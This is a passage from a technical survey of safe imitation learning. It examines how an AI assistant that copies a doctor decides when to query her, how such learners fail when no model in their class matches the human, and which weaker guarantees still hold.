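Christiano still found the approach frightening, because an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior. Kosoy expected most flaws to matter less, because although a biased prior favors worlds that share its bias, attackers who evolved in those worlds would mostly target similar worlds. They would therefore compete less strongly with the true hypothesis in our world.

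The ratio can be huge even if none of the models is treacherous. Suppose the doctor departs from a standard protocol for five arbitrary kinds of message out of $2^{20}$. About $10^{28}$ equally simple models put the five exceptions somewhere else, and some of those mistakes could kill a patient. Cohen's argument about timing doesn't apply to these models, because they err by accident. But the assistant needs at most one query for each kind of message, about a million in all, because each answer tests all the models at once. The ratio can therefore vastly overstate the number of queries. It predicts that number well only when there are as many separate occasions for disagreement as there are models that disagree, as Christiano's example assumes.

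### What later work changes

The worst case can't improve without further assumptions. Zhang and Chaudhuri had already given a formula for the best possible tradeoff between mistakes and queries. For Christiano's 1,000 models, it gives 999 queries if the learner may make no mistakes and one query if it may make one mistake. Later researchers have changed the problem instead.

*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) lets the learner choose its questions. The learner tries to identify a program by asking for its output on chosen inputs. If the learner had given the answer to question $s$ a probability of at most $2^{-\gamma_s}$, that answer multiplies the weight of the true program by at least $2^{\gamma_s}$. Over all the questions, the weight grows by a factor of at least $2^{\sum_s \gamma_s}$. When every question splits the remaining weight evenly, each $\gamma_s$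 is 1, and the learner needs about 30 questions to identify a program that starts with a weight of one in a billion.

An assistant could use this method to find the cutoff in a prescription rule by asking the doctor about imaginary patients. The method would help little when only one model disagrees with the rest on each question. In Christiano's example, each available question has 999 models on one side, so the expected answer has a $\gamma$ of only 0.0014. An assistant also can't put off handling a real patient's message until it has asked about more informative cases.

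A second line of work applies the cautious imitator to new problems, but the imitator still depends on α. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues use it to restrain a system trained to maximize reward. If α is small enough, keeping the system close to the imitator restrains it at least as strongly as keeping it close to the real demonstrator would. The system must also be free to refuse to act, because the imitator sometimes assigns every action zero probability. Models that disagree with all the others still cause as many queries as before, because a small α keeps more of them in the top set.

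*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* and its sequel, by Plaut and colleagues, make the largest departure by not counting models. Their bounds depend instead on the dimension of the policy class, which is 1 for Christiano's models however many there are. Under the local generalization assumption, adding a million plausible doctors need not increase the number of queries, but adding a number to each patient's description does.

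## What happens when no model in the class matches the human?

When no model in the class matches the human, neither the worst-case nor the Bayesian guarantees apply. The learner may keep asking forever, run out of models that fit the human's answers, or become confident in a wrong model and stop asking. The last outcome is the most dangerous because, to an observer, it looks the same as successful learning.

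The prior-weighted bounds give no guarantee when the doctor's policy isn't in the class. A policy with a tiny prior weight $w$ still has a guarantee, though a poor one, but a policy outside the class has a weight of zero. The query bound for the top-set imitator contains the term $1/w$, so it becomes infinite. The lower bound on the probability that her model stays in the top set, $1-\alpha/w$, goes to negative infinity as $w$ approaches zero, however small a positive $\alpha$ is chosen.

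A KWIK learner loses its accuracy guarantee but often keeps its limit on queries, so it stops asking by the time it reaches that limit, even if what it has learned is wrong.

### Three ways to fail

| Failure | What the learner does | What the designer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Endless disagreement | It keeps asking, because the answers never favor one model for long | The query rate doesn't fall |
| No model left | It has nothing to predict with, because the answers contradict every model | An immediate error |
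| False agreement | It acts without asking, because the surviving models share a wrong answer | Queries become rare, as they should |

For an example of endless disagreement, suppose the class has two models of a doctor. One predicts that she phones patients with a certain mild symptom 1/3 of the time, and the other predicts 2/3. But whenever the assistant asks her, she does the opposite of what she did last time. One answer doubles the odds in favor of one model and the next halves them, so the odds never settle in favor of either. The top-set imitator keeps asking her about a third of these messages forever. An enumeration learner with a finite class can't keep asking forever, because every query deletes at least one model.

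A learner has no models left if the human does something that every model ruled out. For example, every model might predict that a doctor will either renew or refuse a prescription, but she orders a blood test instead. Every posterior weight is then zero divided by zero. The program can detect this and hand all decisions back to her.

Unfortunately, the human's answers rule out every model less often than it might seem. With yes-or-no answers, an enumeration learner asks only if at least one model predicts yes and at least one predicts no, so some model remains whatever the doctor answers. In the bar example, at least one pair of patrons always remains, even if two people start fights. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) notes that if the demonstrator is outside the class, the set of policies that fit the data may be empty, or it may be nonempty but lack her policy.

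False agreement can start with a single unusual answer. Suppose a doctor renews a prescription if the last appointment was at most 200 days ago, but refuses one patient at 150 days because of something she remembers about him. The learner considers every cutoff from 0 to 1,023 days. If his request comes first, the learner asks the doctor, she refuses, and it deletes all cutoffs of 150 or more. From then on it refuses everyone between 151 and 200 days without asking, although the doctor would have renewed their prescriptions. It makes at most 150 queries in total, far below its cap of 1,023.

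If a request at 180 days comes first instead, the doctor renews it and the learner deletes every cutoff below 180. The learner then makes only one kind of mistake, which is renewing the unusual patient's prescription without asking. With the same doctor and learner, the error can therefore be small or large depending on the order of the requests.

### An undecided doctor

The two models of the doctor who phones patients also show how a Bayesian imitator reaches false agreement. Suppose she phones each patient independently with probability 1/2 instead of alternating. The models still put that probability at 1/3 and 2/3, they have equal prior weights, and α is 0.01.

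At first, both models are in the top set. The lowest probability either model assigns to phoning is 1/3, and the lowest for not phoning is also 1/3. The imitator therefore takes each action without asking with probability 1/3, and asks the doctor with the remaining 1/3. This is safe, since it takes neither action more often than she would.

The odds in favor of the 2/3 model double each time she phones and halve each time she doesn't. Because she does both equally often, the odds follow a random walk. When one kind of answer leads by six, the trailing model has a weight of 1/65, or 1.5%, and stays in the top set. When the lead reaches seven, that model's weight falls to 1/129, or 0.8%, and it drops out.

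A fair random walk takes $7^2=49$ steps on average to get seven ahead in either direction. So after about 49 queries, spread over about 147 messages, the top set contains a single model and the imitator never asks again. Its probability of phoning a patient stays wrong by 1/6, so over the next 10,000 messages it phones about 3,300 or 6,700 patients, where the doctor would have phoned 5,000.

If one of the two models were true, the theorem would guarantee at least a 98% chance that the true model always stays in the top set, since $\alpha/w=0.01/0.5=0.02$. The exact probability is 128/129, or about 99.2%. The imitator would need about 21 queries on average.

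The number of queries isn't a reliable sign of the problem. With the undecided doctor, the imitator stops asking within 21 queries in about 27% of runs.

Nor does a smaller α solve it. The table adds a doctor who phones with probability 0.55, for whom the 2/3 model is closer to the truth:

| α | Lead that removes a model | Average queries, doctor at 0.5 | Average queries if one model is true | Chance of settling on the worse model, doctor at 0.55 |
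|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 7 | 49 | 21 | 20% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 20 | 400 | 60 | 1.8% |
| $10^{-12}$ | 40 | 1,600 | 120 | 0.03% |

More caution delays the mistake and makes the imitator more likely to pick the better of two wrong models, but the imitator still ends up with a wrong model and stops asking the human.

The KWIK method for noisy answers does no better. The 1/3 model's squared error is larger by 1/3 when the doctor phones, and the 2/3 model's is larger by the same amount when she doesn't. Comparing the models over a batch of answers is therefore like tossing a fair coin repeatedly. The learner deletes the model with the larger total error and predicts with the other. If the learner's tolerance is 0.1, every later prediction breaks the KWIK rules.

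### Which wrong model wins

With enough evidence, a posterior usually favors the model closest to the truth in KL divergence. Let μ stand for the human's real probabilities. For two models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the average change in the log odds from one answer is

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\ln\frac{\pi_1(a)}{\pi_2(a)}\Big]=\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_2)-\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_1).$$

If $\pi_1$ is closer to the human, this is positive, and the odds favoring $\pi_1$ tend to grow with every answer. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates near the closest models that the prior allows.

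Several models may tie for closest to the human. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, shows that the posterior eventually stays within a set that can have more than one member, and that it need not converge within that set. This applies to the undecided doctor, since both models are 0.059 nats away from her. If the assistant saw all her replies, the odds would never settle, and each model's weight would rise above 99% again and again. The top-set imitator stops collecting evidence as soon as one model is far enough ahead, so its choice of that model becomes permanent.

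The model closest to the human in KL divergence may be more harmful than one further away. Suppose 1% of messages are urgent, and the doctor phones 90% of urgent patients and 50% of routine ones. Model A is right about routine messages but gives a 10% chance that she phones an urgent patient. Model B is right about urgent messages but gives a 60% chance that she phones a routine patient. Averaged over all messages, the divergence is 0.0176 nats for A and 0.0202 for B. A learner that sees every reply therefore ends up with A, and phones one urgent patient in ten.

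The top-set imitator would probably choose B, because it asks more often where the models disagree. With both models in the top set, it asks the human about 80% of urgent messages and 10% of routine ones. Over the messages it asks about, A's divergence averages 0.0141 nats per message and B's averages 0.0020. The learner's choice of questions therefore partly determines which wrong model it ends up with.

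Economists study a related feedback loop in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019). Their agent has a possibly wrong model of its environment, acts on that model, and learns from the consequences. They point out that the agent's actions sometimes never converge.

Even when a single model is best, the posterior can move away from it. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows this in simulations of curve fitting. In the simplest example, the true curve is a flat line at zero. About half the points scatter around it, and the other half lie exactly at the origin. The models are polynomials of degree up to 50, and all of them wrongly assume that the noise is equally strong everywhere. The flat line is the closest model in KL divergence, makes the best predictions, and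 has substantial prior weight. Yet with 100 points, the posterior fits a wavy curve that predicts badly. In the paper's main experiments, the posterior moved to more and more complex models as the data increased.

Ordinary Bayesian inference worked very well when Grünwald and van Ommen left out the points at the origin, even though those points lie exactly on the right curve. Their explanation is that a mixture of wrong models can predict the data better, as measured by log probability, than any single model in the class. The posterior then favors a spread of complicated models that predict well together, even though each is far from the truth.

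The undecided doctor is a small example of this. Before any data arrive, the equal mixture of the two models predicts that she phones with probability 1/2, which is right. Each model on its own is wrong, so learning can only make the prediction worse.

Grünwald and van Ommen say that whether their effect occurs in real data needs further study. In a variant with a single model of fixed size, the posterior eventually recovered but needed far more data than it would have with a correct model. A doctor who always handles some messages the same way but varies on others would violate the same assumption of equal noise.

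### Small mismatches in long tasks

An imitator doesn't need an exact model if its errors stay in proportion to the mismatch. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study how far this is possible for a learner that trains on recordings and can't ask questions. Let $D^2(\pi,\pi^*)$ be the squared Hellinger distance between the whole sequences of $H$ steps that a policy π and the demonstrator $\pi^*$ produce. They look for a learned policy $\hat\pi$ with

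$$D^2(\hat\pi,\pi^*)\le C\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D^2(\pi,\pi^*)+\text{an error that vanishes with more data}.$$

If the demonstrator is in the class, the minimum is zero, and the standard method of maximizing the log probability of each recorded action works well for sequences of any length. Otherwise the factor $C$ matters:

| Method | Factor $C$ |
|---|---|
| Maximizing the log probability of each action | At least proportional to $H$, and infinite in some cases |
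| Any method that fits one step at a time | At least proportional to $H$ in the worst case, even with unlimited data |
| A statistical method called the ρ-estimator | Constant, but the computation is impractical |

Suppose the best model in the class has a squared distance of 0.0001 from the doctor over a conversation of 1,000 steps. Ignoring constants, following that model lowers a reward between 0 and 1 by at most 0.01. If the factor is 1,000, the learned policy has a squared distance of 0.1 and can lower the reward by up to about 0.32.

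The infinite cases arise when a model gives zero probability to something the demonstrator does even once, however good the model is otherwise. A Bayesian posterior has the same weakness because it multiplies the same probabilities. If a model matches a doctor perfectly except that it rules out something she does once in 1,000 messages, the first such answer permanently reduces its posterior weight to zero, while a model that treats every reply as equally likely keeps a positive weight.

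Better algorithms can't remove the problem entirely. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, there is a simple class of language models for which every efficient algorithm has a factor that grows at least as fast as some power of the length $H$. When there are only two possible actions per step, they can reduce the factor to $H/K$ for any fixed $K$, but the computation required rises steeply with $K$.

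The proof of the lower bound for step-by-step methods uses a mismatch of only $2^{-H}$, so even $H$ times that amount is negligible for a long sequence. For the standard log-probability method, however, the growth also occurs with larger mismatches. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether learners that can question the demonstrator do better, although their lower bound already covers some such learners.

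### A correct demonstrator is not enough

A wrong model class can make the imitator fail almost every time, even if the demonstrator never makes a mistake. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* for a learner that picks the model with the highest likelihood. Each of its models treats some set of answers as correct and chooses among them with equal probability. The demonstrator may prefer some correct answers to others, so she may not match any model.

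Consider an example with the same elements as their theorem. There are 200 possible replies to one kind of message. Model A chooses among 100 of them with equal probability, and model B does the same with 101. Only one reply is on both lists. B's list is the correct one, and the doctor always sends the shared reply.

Each of the human's answers has probability 1/100 under model A and 1/101 under model B, so each answer multiplies the odds in favor of A by 1.01. After 1,000 answers, the odds are about 21,000 to 1. But A chooses evenly among 100 replies, 99 of which are unacceptable.

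With equal prior weights and α = 0.01, the top-set imitator at first asks the doctor 99% of the time, because every reply except the shared one has zero probability under A or B. The rest of the time it sends the shared reply. It makes no mistakes during this phase. After 462 queries, B drops out of the top set, and the imitator stops asking and sends an unacceptable reply 99% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues conjecture that the imitator will rarely cause a bad event if the best approximation in the class rarely does. This example is consistent with that conjecture if "best" means closest in KL divergence, because A is the closest model by that measure. But the imitator discards B, which never sends a bad reply, so having a safe model in the class is not enough to keep the imitator safe.

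### Stopping when models disagree

Goel and colleagues analyzed theoretically how much the option to stop helps. Their learner trains on a demonstrator's recorded actions in one environment, then acts in another. In the second environment, it has seen only the situations the demonstrator got into. It follows one policy that fits the recordings and stops as soon as any of $K$ other policies, called validators, disagrees with it.

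For a demonstrator outside the class, they choose the policy that departs from her least often and accept validators that don't fit perfectly. Let Δ be the chance that the best policy in the class departs from her at some point in an episode, in whichever environment this is more likely. With unlimited data and one natural choice of settings, the expected stopping rate in the first environment is at most

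$$(K+1)\Delta+\frac1K,$$

and the expected regret in the second, as a share of the highest possible cost, is at most $\Delta+K\Delta+1/K$. If Δ is 1%, ten validators give a limit of 21% on both. If Δ is 0.01%, 100 validators give a limit of about 2%.

Adding validators stops helping beyond some point because the validators are wrong too. With Δ at 1%, the bound for 100 validators is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Goel and colleagues combine several sets of validators to make the result more reliable, but only when the demonstrator is in the class. Otherwise, this step would multiply the error from the mismatch.

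The guarantee has the same form if one person provides the training recordings and another provides the examples from the new environment. Δ then measures how well a single policy can match both people. If the two people act very differently in comparable situations, no policy can match both, and the guarantee is weak.

### When a mismatch matters

Experiments with language models confirm that imitation gets harder when the class lacks the demonstrator. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic puzzles and math problems. In one condition, the demonstrator was a copy of the learner's starting model improved with reinforcement learning, so the learner could certainly represent it. Training on the demonstrator's recorded answers was enough to match its performance. In the other, the recorded answers came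 from a source outside the class. For grade-school math, this was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much stronger model that solves over 95% of the problems, and the learner fell well short of it.

Zhang and colleagues prove that when no model in the class matches the human, recordings can be a poor source of information even for a one-step task. The demonstrator may usually give correct answers that the learner can't produce, and only rarely one that it can. If one recording in $C$ contains an answer the learner can produce, the number of recordings it needs grows in proportion to $C$.

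But a large difference in behavior needn't mean a large difference in results. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with a small model trained to imitate it, using 840 answers from each model to competition math problems. Answer lengths alone showed that the total variation distance between the models was at least about 30%, but their success rates differed by only 5.5 percentage points. A doctor's assistant might likewise differ from the doctor mainly in wording. Theorems that compare the probabilities of exact replies can't distinguish differences in wording from differences in treatment.

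Asking the demonstrator may also become less useful when she is outside the class. The thesis *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a reinforcement learner that can ask how much future reward the demonstrator would collect after a given action. If the demonstrator's policy is in the class, a few such questions can greatly reduce the data the learner needs. The thesis proves that if her policy is outside the class, asking does not improve the worst-case statistical guarantee. Zhang and colleagues show that feedback on the learner's own answers does help a mismatched learner, provided the demonstrator's preferences either track the reward or differ from it only in ways the learner can't copy.

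### How far do people depart from a fixed policy?

The answer depends on what counts as a policy. In KWIK theory, the same input always has the same right answer or the same probabilities. In the framework of Cohen and colleagues, a policy can depend on the whole history, so a doctor who gradually becomes stricter still follows a single policy, but the designer's class may not contain that policy. Joshi and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that the class does, because this requires a model of how particular people produce their answers, not just of which answers are correct.

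Researchers often assume that people depart from a model only slightly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for a human who is a little mistaken about the goal of the task, or who is more or less random than the learner expects. The learner infers the human's goal and applies it in new environments. If the human slightly misunderstands the task, the learner's usual error grows only by the performance she herself loses. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) mentions work that instead treats slips as contamination, where some of the actions shown to the learner come from a different policy.

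The medical evidence gives reason to expect larger departures, but it doesn't measure them directly. Physicians disagreed with each other in the Utah prescription pilot, so if several doctors take turns answering an assistant's queries, the "demonstrator" changes whenever a different doctor answers. Seegmiller and colleagues found that software drafts matched clinicians' replies poorly. The model class could be wrong, but the mismatch could also come from imperfect training, missing information, or there being several good ways to write the same message.

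Missing information does less damage if it varies independently from one message to the next, because the learner can treat its effect as randomness. Lasting influences are harder to handle. Suppose the doctor phones 10% of patients in busy weeks and 90% in quiet ones, and half the weeks are busy. Averaged over the year, she phones 50%, like the undecided doctor. But if the assistant with the two models starts in a busy week, it drops the 2/3 model after only about nine queries. In a later quiet week, she would phone 90% of patients, but the assistant phones only a third of patients, without asking her.

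New medical guidelines can have the same effect. If they lead the doctor to shorten her renewal cutoff from 200 days to 100, an enumeration learner that has already settled on 200 will keep renewing the prescriptions she would now refuse, because it no longer queries her.

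## What can be guaranteed without assuming a correct model of the human?

A learner can have a guarantee when no model in its class matches the human, but the guarantee is weaker or depends on a different assumption. Some methods need one model to be close to the human on every input. Others guarantee only that the learner will do about as well as the best available rule, or that its long-run error rate will stay near a target. Agreement among several models can also limit the risk of a harmful answer if enough of the models are safe.

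### Allowing a known error

Learning theorists call a setting without realizability "agnostic". In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári allow the learner's models to have some approximation error.

Suppose an assistant predicts how many days a doctor will wait before seeing a patient again. No model matches her exactly, but the designer knows that one of them is always within $D$ days of her choice. The learner can't be expected to get within a tiny ε, so a relaxed KWIK rule would allow errors up to some multiple of $D$. If the class is finite and her answers contain no noise, enumeration needs only small changes:

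1. The learner keeps every model that has been within $D$ of all her answers so far.
2. If the predictions of these models span a range of at most $2D$, the learner predicts the midpoint.
3. Otherwise it asks. Her answer can't be within $D$ of both the highest and the lowest prediction, so the learner can delete at least one model.

The learner never deletes the closest model. Whenever the learner predicts, that model's output is within $D$ of the midpoint and the doctor's choice is within $D$ of that output, so the prediction is within $2D$ of her choice. The learner still makes at most $|H|-1$ queries.

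No learner can guarantee a smaller error in general. Suppose $D$ is 2, one model always predicts 10 days, and the other always predicts 14. However often the learner has asked the doctor, she has chosen 12 every time, which fits both models. Next time she might choose 8 or 16, so any prediction could be off by at least 4 days.

The relaxed rule changes the outcome for the undecided doctor, who phones half her patients although the models predict 1/3 and 2/3. Here $D$ is 1/6 and the two predictions differ by exactly $2D$, so the learner predicts 1/2 without ever asking. This prediction is exactly right, but only by luck, since the rule allows an error of up to 1/3.

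For other classes, the relaxation can require many more queries. Szita and Szepesvári found that agnostic learning can be substantially slower, even for simple problems. Linear prediction shows how this can happen. Balsubramani notes that $n$ queries are enough if the answer is a weighted sum of $n$ known features and the model is exact.

Now suppose the model can be wrong by up to $D=0.2$, and treat each input and each list of weights as an arrow of length 1. A model's prediction is the dot product of the two arrows, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. In 1,000 dimensions, at most 1,000 arrows can be exactly perpendicular, but at least 22,000 can be nearly so, with every dot product between −0.2 and 0.2. An adversary presents these arrows one at a time, and every answer so far has been 0. The next answer could still be 1, because the model whose weights match the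 new arrow predicts 1 there and is within 0.2 of every earlier answer. By the same reasoning, the next answer could be −1.

The learner therefore has to ask about all 22,000 inputs. With 2,000 features, the same argument gives more than 480 million queries, compared with 2,000 for an exact model. Tolerating larger errors doesn't help much, since even a learner that is allowed to be wrong by 0.9 has to ask every time.

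With yes-or-no answers, the relaxed rule is useless if the doctor makes even one exception, because every wrong answer has the maximum possible error. Counting exceptions works better, but only for a learner that is allowed to make mistakes. Suppose the learner is told after each guess whether it was right, and $M$ mistakes are enough when the person follows the model exactly. *Bounds on the price of feedback for mistake-bounded online learning* (2024) includes a short proof that $4.4035\,(M+\eta)$ mistakes are enough if the person departs from the model on at most $\eta$ steps. For 1,024 possible prescription cutoffs, $M$ is 10, so allowing five exceptions raises the limit from 10 mistakes to 66.

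### Doing as well as the best rule in a list

Another approach assumes nothing about the person and compares the learner with a list of rules. In *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017), each of $K$ "experts" has a rule for predicting and a rule for abstaining. An expert might compute a weighted sum, predict from its sign, and abstain when the sum is close to zero. A mistake adds 1 to the learner's loss, and an abstention adds $c$. On each step the learner picks an expert at random, favoring those that have done well, and predicts or abstains as that expert does.

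For any sequence of inputs and answers, the learner's expected total cost exceeds that of the best single expert by at most

$$\sqrt{2(c^2+1)\,T\ln K}.$$

With 1,000 experts, $c=0.1$ and a million messages, this is about 3,700, or 0.37% of the messages.

Suppose the doctor shortens her renewal cutoff from 200 days to 100 halfway through the run, and 30% of requests fall between the two cutoffs. Any fixed cutoff is wrong on about half of these requests, or 15% of the total. An expert that abstains on all of them has an average loss of 0.1 × 30% = 3% per message, so if the list includes that expert, the learner's average loss is at most about 3.4%. If the list contains only fixed cutoffs that never abstain, the guarantee allows the learner to be wrong on more than 15% of requests.

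The designer can improve the guarantee by including an expert that always abstains. The learner's average loss is then at most $c$ plus the average regret, whatever the doctor is like. But the guarantee is still weak when the stakes are high. Suppose a mistake is as bad as 1,000 abstentions, so $c=0.001$. Over a million messages, always abstaining gives a total loss of 1,000, while the regret bound alone is about 3,700. The theorem therefore allows the learner to do several times worse than an assistant that forwards everything, and to do so by making mistakes. The regret bound falls below the loss from always abstaining only after about 14 million messages.

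The learner of Cortes and colleagues also sees the right answer only when it predicts, whereas a learner in the act-or-query protocol sees it only when it queries. An assistant could make up for this by querying the doctor on a fixed share $p$ of messages, chosen at random, and scoring every expert on those answers. By a standard argument, the regret bound then rises to about $\sqrt{2T\ln K/p}$, plus $c$ for each extra query. In the earlier example with $c=0.1$, querying 5% of messages gives a bound of about 16,600 plus at most 5,000, or 2.2% of messages instead of 0.37%.

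Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015) give a relative guarantee for each answer, not just for the total. Their classifier learns from a training sample and abstains on some inputs. With high probability, every answer it does give matches that of the best classifier in the class. This holds without assuming realizability, but if the best classifier gets one rare kind of message wrong, the learner can make the same mistake.

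### Describing a person with a set of probabilities

The designer can also choose a model that assumes less about the human and is therefore more likely to be correct. Instead of assuming that the doctor phones 50% of patients, the designer might assume only that the probability of phoning a patient is always between 10% and 90%. This is true of the doctor who phones 10% in busy weeks and 90% in quiet ones, and the designer doesn't need to know which weeks are busy.

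*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) develops this idea for a learner that collects rewards. The idea is part of a wider theory that Kosoy calls infra-Bayesianism, which replaces single probability distributions with sets of them. The paper's example is a household robot. Fixed probabilities can describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but not the people around it, who may also react to what the robot did earlier.

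In this framework, a model $M$ assigns to each action $a$ a convex set $M(a)$ of probability distributions over what the learner may observe. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. On each step, the environment may use any distribution in the set, including the worst one for the learner given everything that has happened so far. A model is true if the environment always uses distributions from the model's sets, so several models can be true at once.

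If $r$ is the reward, the regret against a true model is

$$T\,\max_a\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\mathbb{E}_\mu[r]\;-\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big].$$

The first term is what the learner could be sure of earning if it knew $M$ and nothing else.

Suppose an assistant can forward a request to the doctor, which always earns a reward of 0.6, or draft a reply for her approval, which earns 1 if she approves it and 0 if she doesn't. Under one model of the doctor, she approves each draft with a probability of at least 70%, and under another, at least 40%. Drafting therefore guarantees an expected reward of 0.7 under the first model but only 0.4 under the second, where the best guarantee is the 0.6 from forwarding.

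If her approval rate moves unpredictably between 75% and 95%, both models are true, and a learner with low regret must earn nearly 0.7 per request on average. If it moves between 50% and 90%, only the second model is true, and the learner is guaranteed only about 0.6, which it could get by forwarding everything. The designer can also include a model that allows any approval rate. This model guarantees 0.6 and is always true, so the learner is guaranteed about 0.6 with any doctor.

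Here the truth only has to lie inside one of the sets, which is a much easier condition to meet than matching a single distribution. Appel and Kosoy point out that methods assuming a known error typically need the model to be close to the truth everywhere, while realistic approximations often fail outside particular regions. Sets avoid this problem because they can be narrow for ordinary messages and wide for unusual ones. But if every set is too narrow to contain the truth, the guarantee fails as it does for an ordinary model that is wrong, and if the sets are very wide, the guarantee is weak.

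For $N$ models and a failure probability δ, their main theorem gives a regret of at most

$$2T\,G_\varepsilon+\sqrt T\Big(1.7+\sqrt{2\ln\tfrac1\delta}\Big)+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{T}}.$$

$G_\varepsilon$ is a version of the "decision-estimation coefficient". It measures how much reward per step the learner may have to give up because it can't tell apart the models within about ε of its current beliefs. If $G_\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to ε and δ is small enough, the regret grows roughly as $\sqrt T$. The regret depends on the number of models only through its logarithm, as in ordinary Bayesian prediction.

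The learner forms its beliefs through a simulated prediction market. Each model has a bettor that bets against the market odds when they fall outside the model's sets. The learner sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds kept straying from a true model, its bettor would eventually own more than the total wealth, which is impossible. An additional bettor profits when the market's reward forecast is too high, because a forecast can fit a true model and still be too optimistic. For example, if a model implies that drafts earn at least 0.7 and they actually earn 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 is still consistent with the model.

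For tasks in which actions affect later situations, Appel and Kosoy bound the regret over $T$ episodes by about $\sqrt{H^2S^3AT}$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. With 20 steps, 10 states and two actions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound guarantees an average regret of 0.1 per episode only after about 80 million episodes. Their algorithm is also computationally inefficient. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies this problem for bandits, a simpler setting in which actions don't affect later steps.

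Another obstacle for the doctor's assistant is that the learner must be able to calculate its reward from its own action and observations. The assistant gets no feedback when it replies without asking, so its reward can't depend on whether those replies were right. Designers could treat querying as an action with a penalty, but they would still need a rule that makes the learner check enough of its own replies.

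### Adjusting to a target error rate

Conformal prediction puts a range around a prediction and adjusts the range according to how often the truth falls outside it. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) uses it to decide when a robot should ask for help. The robot can use any method to predict the person's action, with no assumption that the method is good.

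Suppose again that the assistant predicts how many days the doctor will wait before a follow-up. Its range extends $q_t$ days on either side of the prediction, and it aims for her choice to fall outside the range on a share ρ of steps. Let $p_t$ be the probability that it sees her choice on step $t$, either because it asks or because she steps in. When it does see her choice, it updates

$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\frac{\gamma}{p_t}\,(\text{miss}_t-\rho),$$

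where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if her choice fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustments. When it doesn't see her choice, the range stays the same. If ρ is 10%, $\gamma$ is 0.2 days and $p_t$ is always 0.2, each miss that it sees widens the range by 0.9 days on either side and each hit narrows it by 0.1. These changes balance when one choice in ten is a miss.

The average miss rate over $T$ steps then differs from ρ by at most

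$$\frac{B+\gamma/p}{\gamma\,T},$$

where $p$ is the constant value of $p_t$ and $B$ is the largest possible error in a prediction. The bound has to be read as an average over which steps the learner happens to observe, because in an unlucky run it might observe none. With $B=30$ days, the miss rate is within one percentage point of its target after 15,500 messages.

The proof doesn't depend on how the doctor behaves. Once the range covers every possible choice, there are no more misses, so the range can't widen further. If it shrinks to nothing, every choice is a miss and it widens again. So $q_t$ stays between roughly 0 and $B$. Too many misses would push it above that interval, and too few would push it below. Dividing by $p_t$ weights each observed step to account for the steps the learner didn't see.

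This division is also why the learner can never stop checking. If $p_t$ reaches zero, the learner cannot detect its errors, which is how an enumeration learner misses a change in the doctor's guidelines. The conformal method requires permanent spot checks, much like the 10% sample in the second phase of the Utah prescription pilot, but these checks allow the range to widen if the doctor changes.

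Zhao and colleagues' system, ConformalDAgger, makes the robot ask when the range is wide. They compared it with EnsembleDAgger, which asks when several trained copies of the robot's policy disagree and a separate classifier predicts that the robot's action will differ from the expert's. In a simulation, a robot carried a cup to an expert's preferred place, and the expert changed that preference in a later trial. Before the change, the expert controlled the robot about 20% of the time. ConformalDAgger immediately raised this to about 60%, while EnsembleDAgger stayed near 30%. At the change, the expert's actions fell outside ConformalDAgger's range up to 40% of the time, compared with 100% for EnsembleDAgger. When the expert's preference stayed the same, the two methods performed similarly.

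This result fits the earlier problem of false agreement, where copies of a policy that learned from the same old demonstrations can all agree on what the expert used to do. Zhao and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that wiped marker lines off a whiteboard. When the person switched from straight strokes to a zigzag, ConformalDAgger asked for more help than EnsembleDAgger and learned a more distinct zigzag.

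The guarantee limits the long-run miss rate, not the chance of a miss on any particular step, so the misses may fall mostly on the steps when the learner acts alone. If it acts alone on half the steps and the overall miss rate is 10%, up to 20% of its own actions could be misses. An adversary could make the misses fall on the most dangerous messages. A learner can even meet the 10% target by giving ranges that cover every possible action on nine of every ten steps and no actions on the tenth. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is about the long run, while real robots operate for a limited time.

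### Requiring several models to agree

The remaining approach gives up on predicting the human and only tries to avoid harmful answers. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, start with $k$ models, of which at least $s$ are safe, though nobody knows which. The models could be language models from different developers. The method needs to draw answers from each one and to compute the probability that each gives to any answer. It then works as follows:

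1. It picks a model at random and draws an answer $y$ from it.
2. It looks up the probability that each of the $k$ models gives to $y$. It accepts $y$ with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ smallest of these, divided by the average of all $k$.
3. If it rejects $y$, it tries again. After $R$ rejections it abstains.

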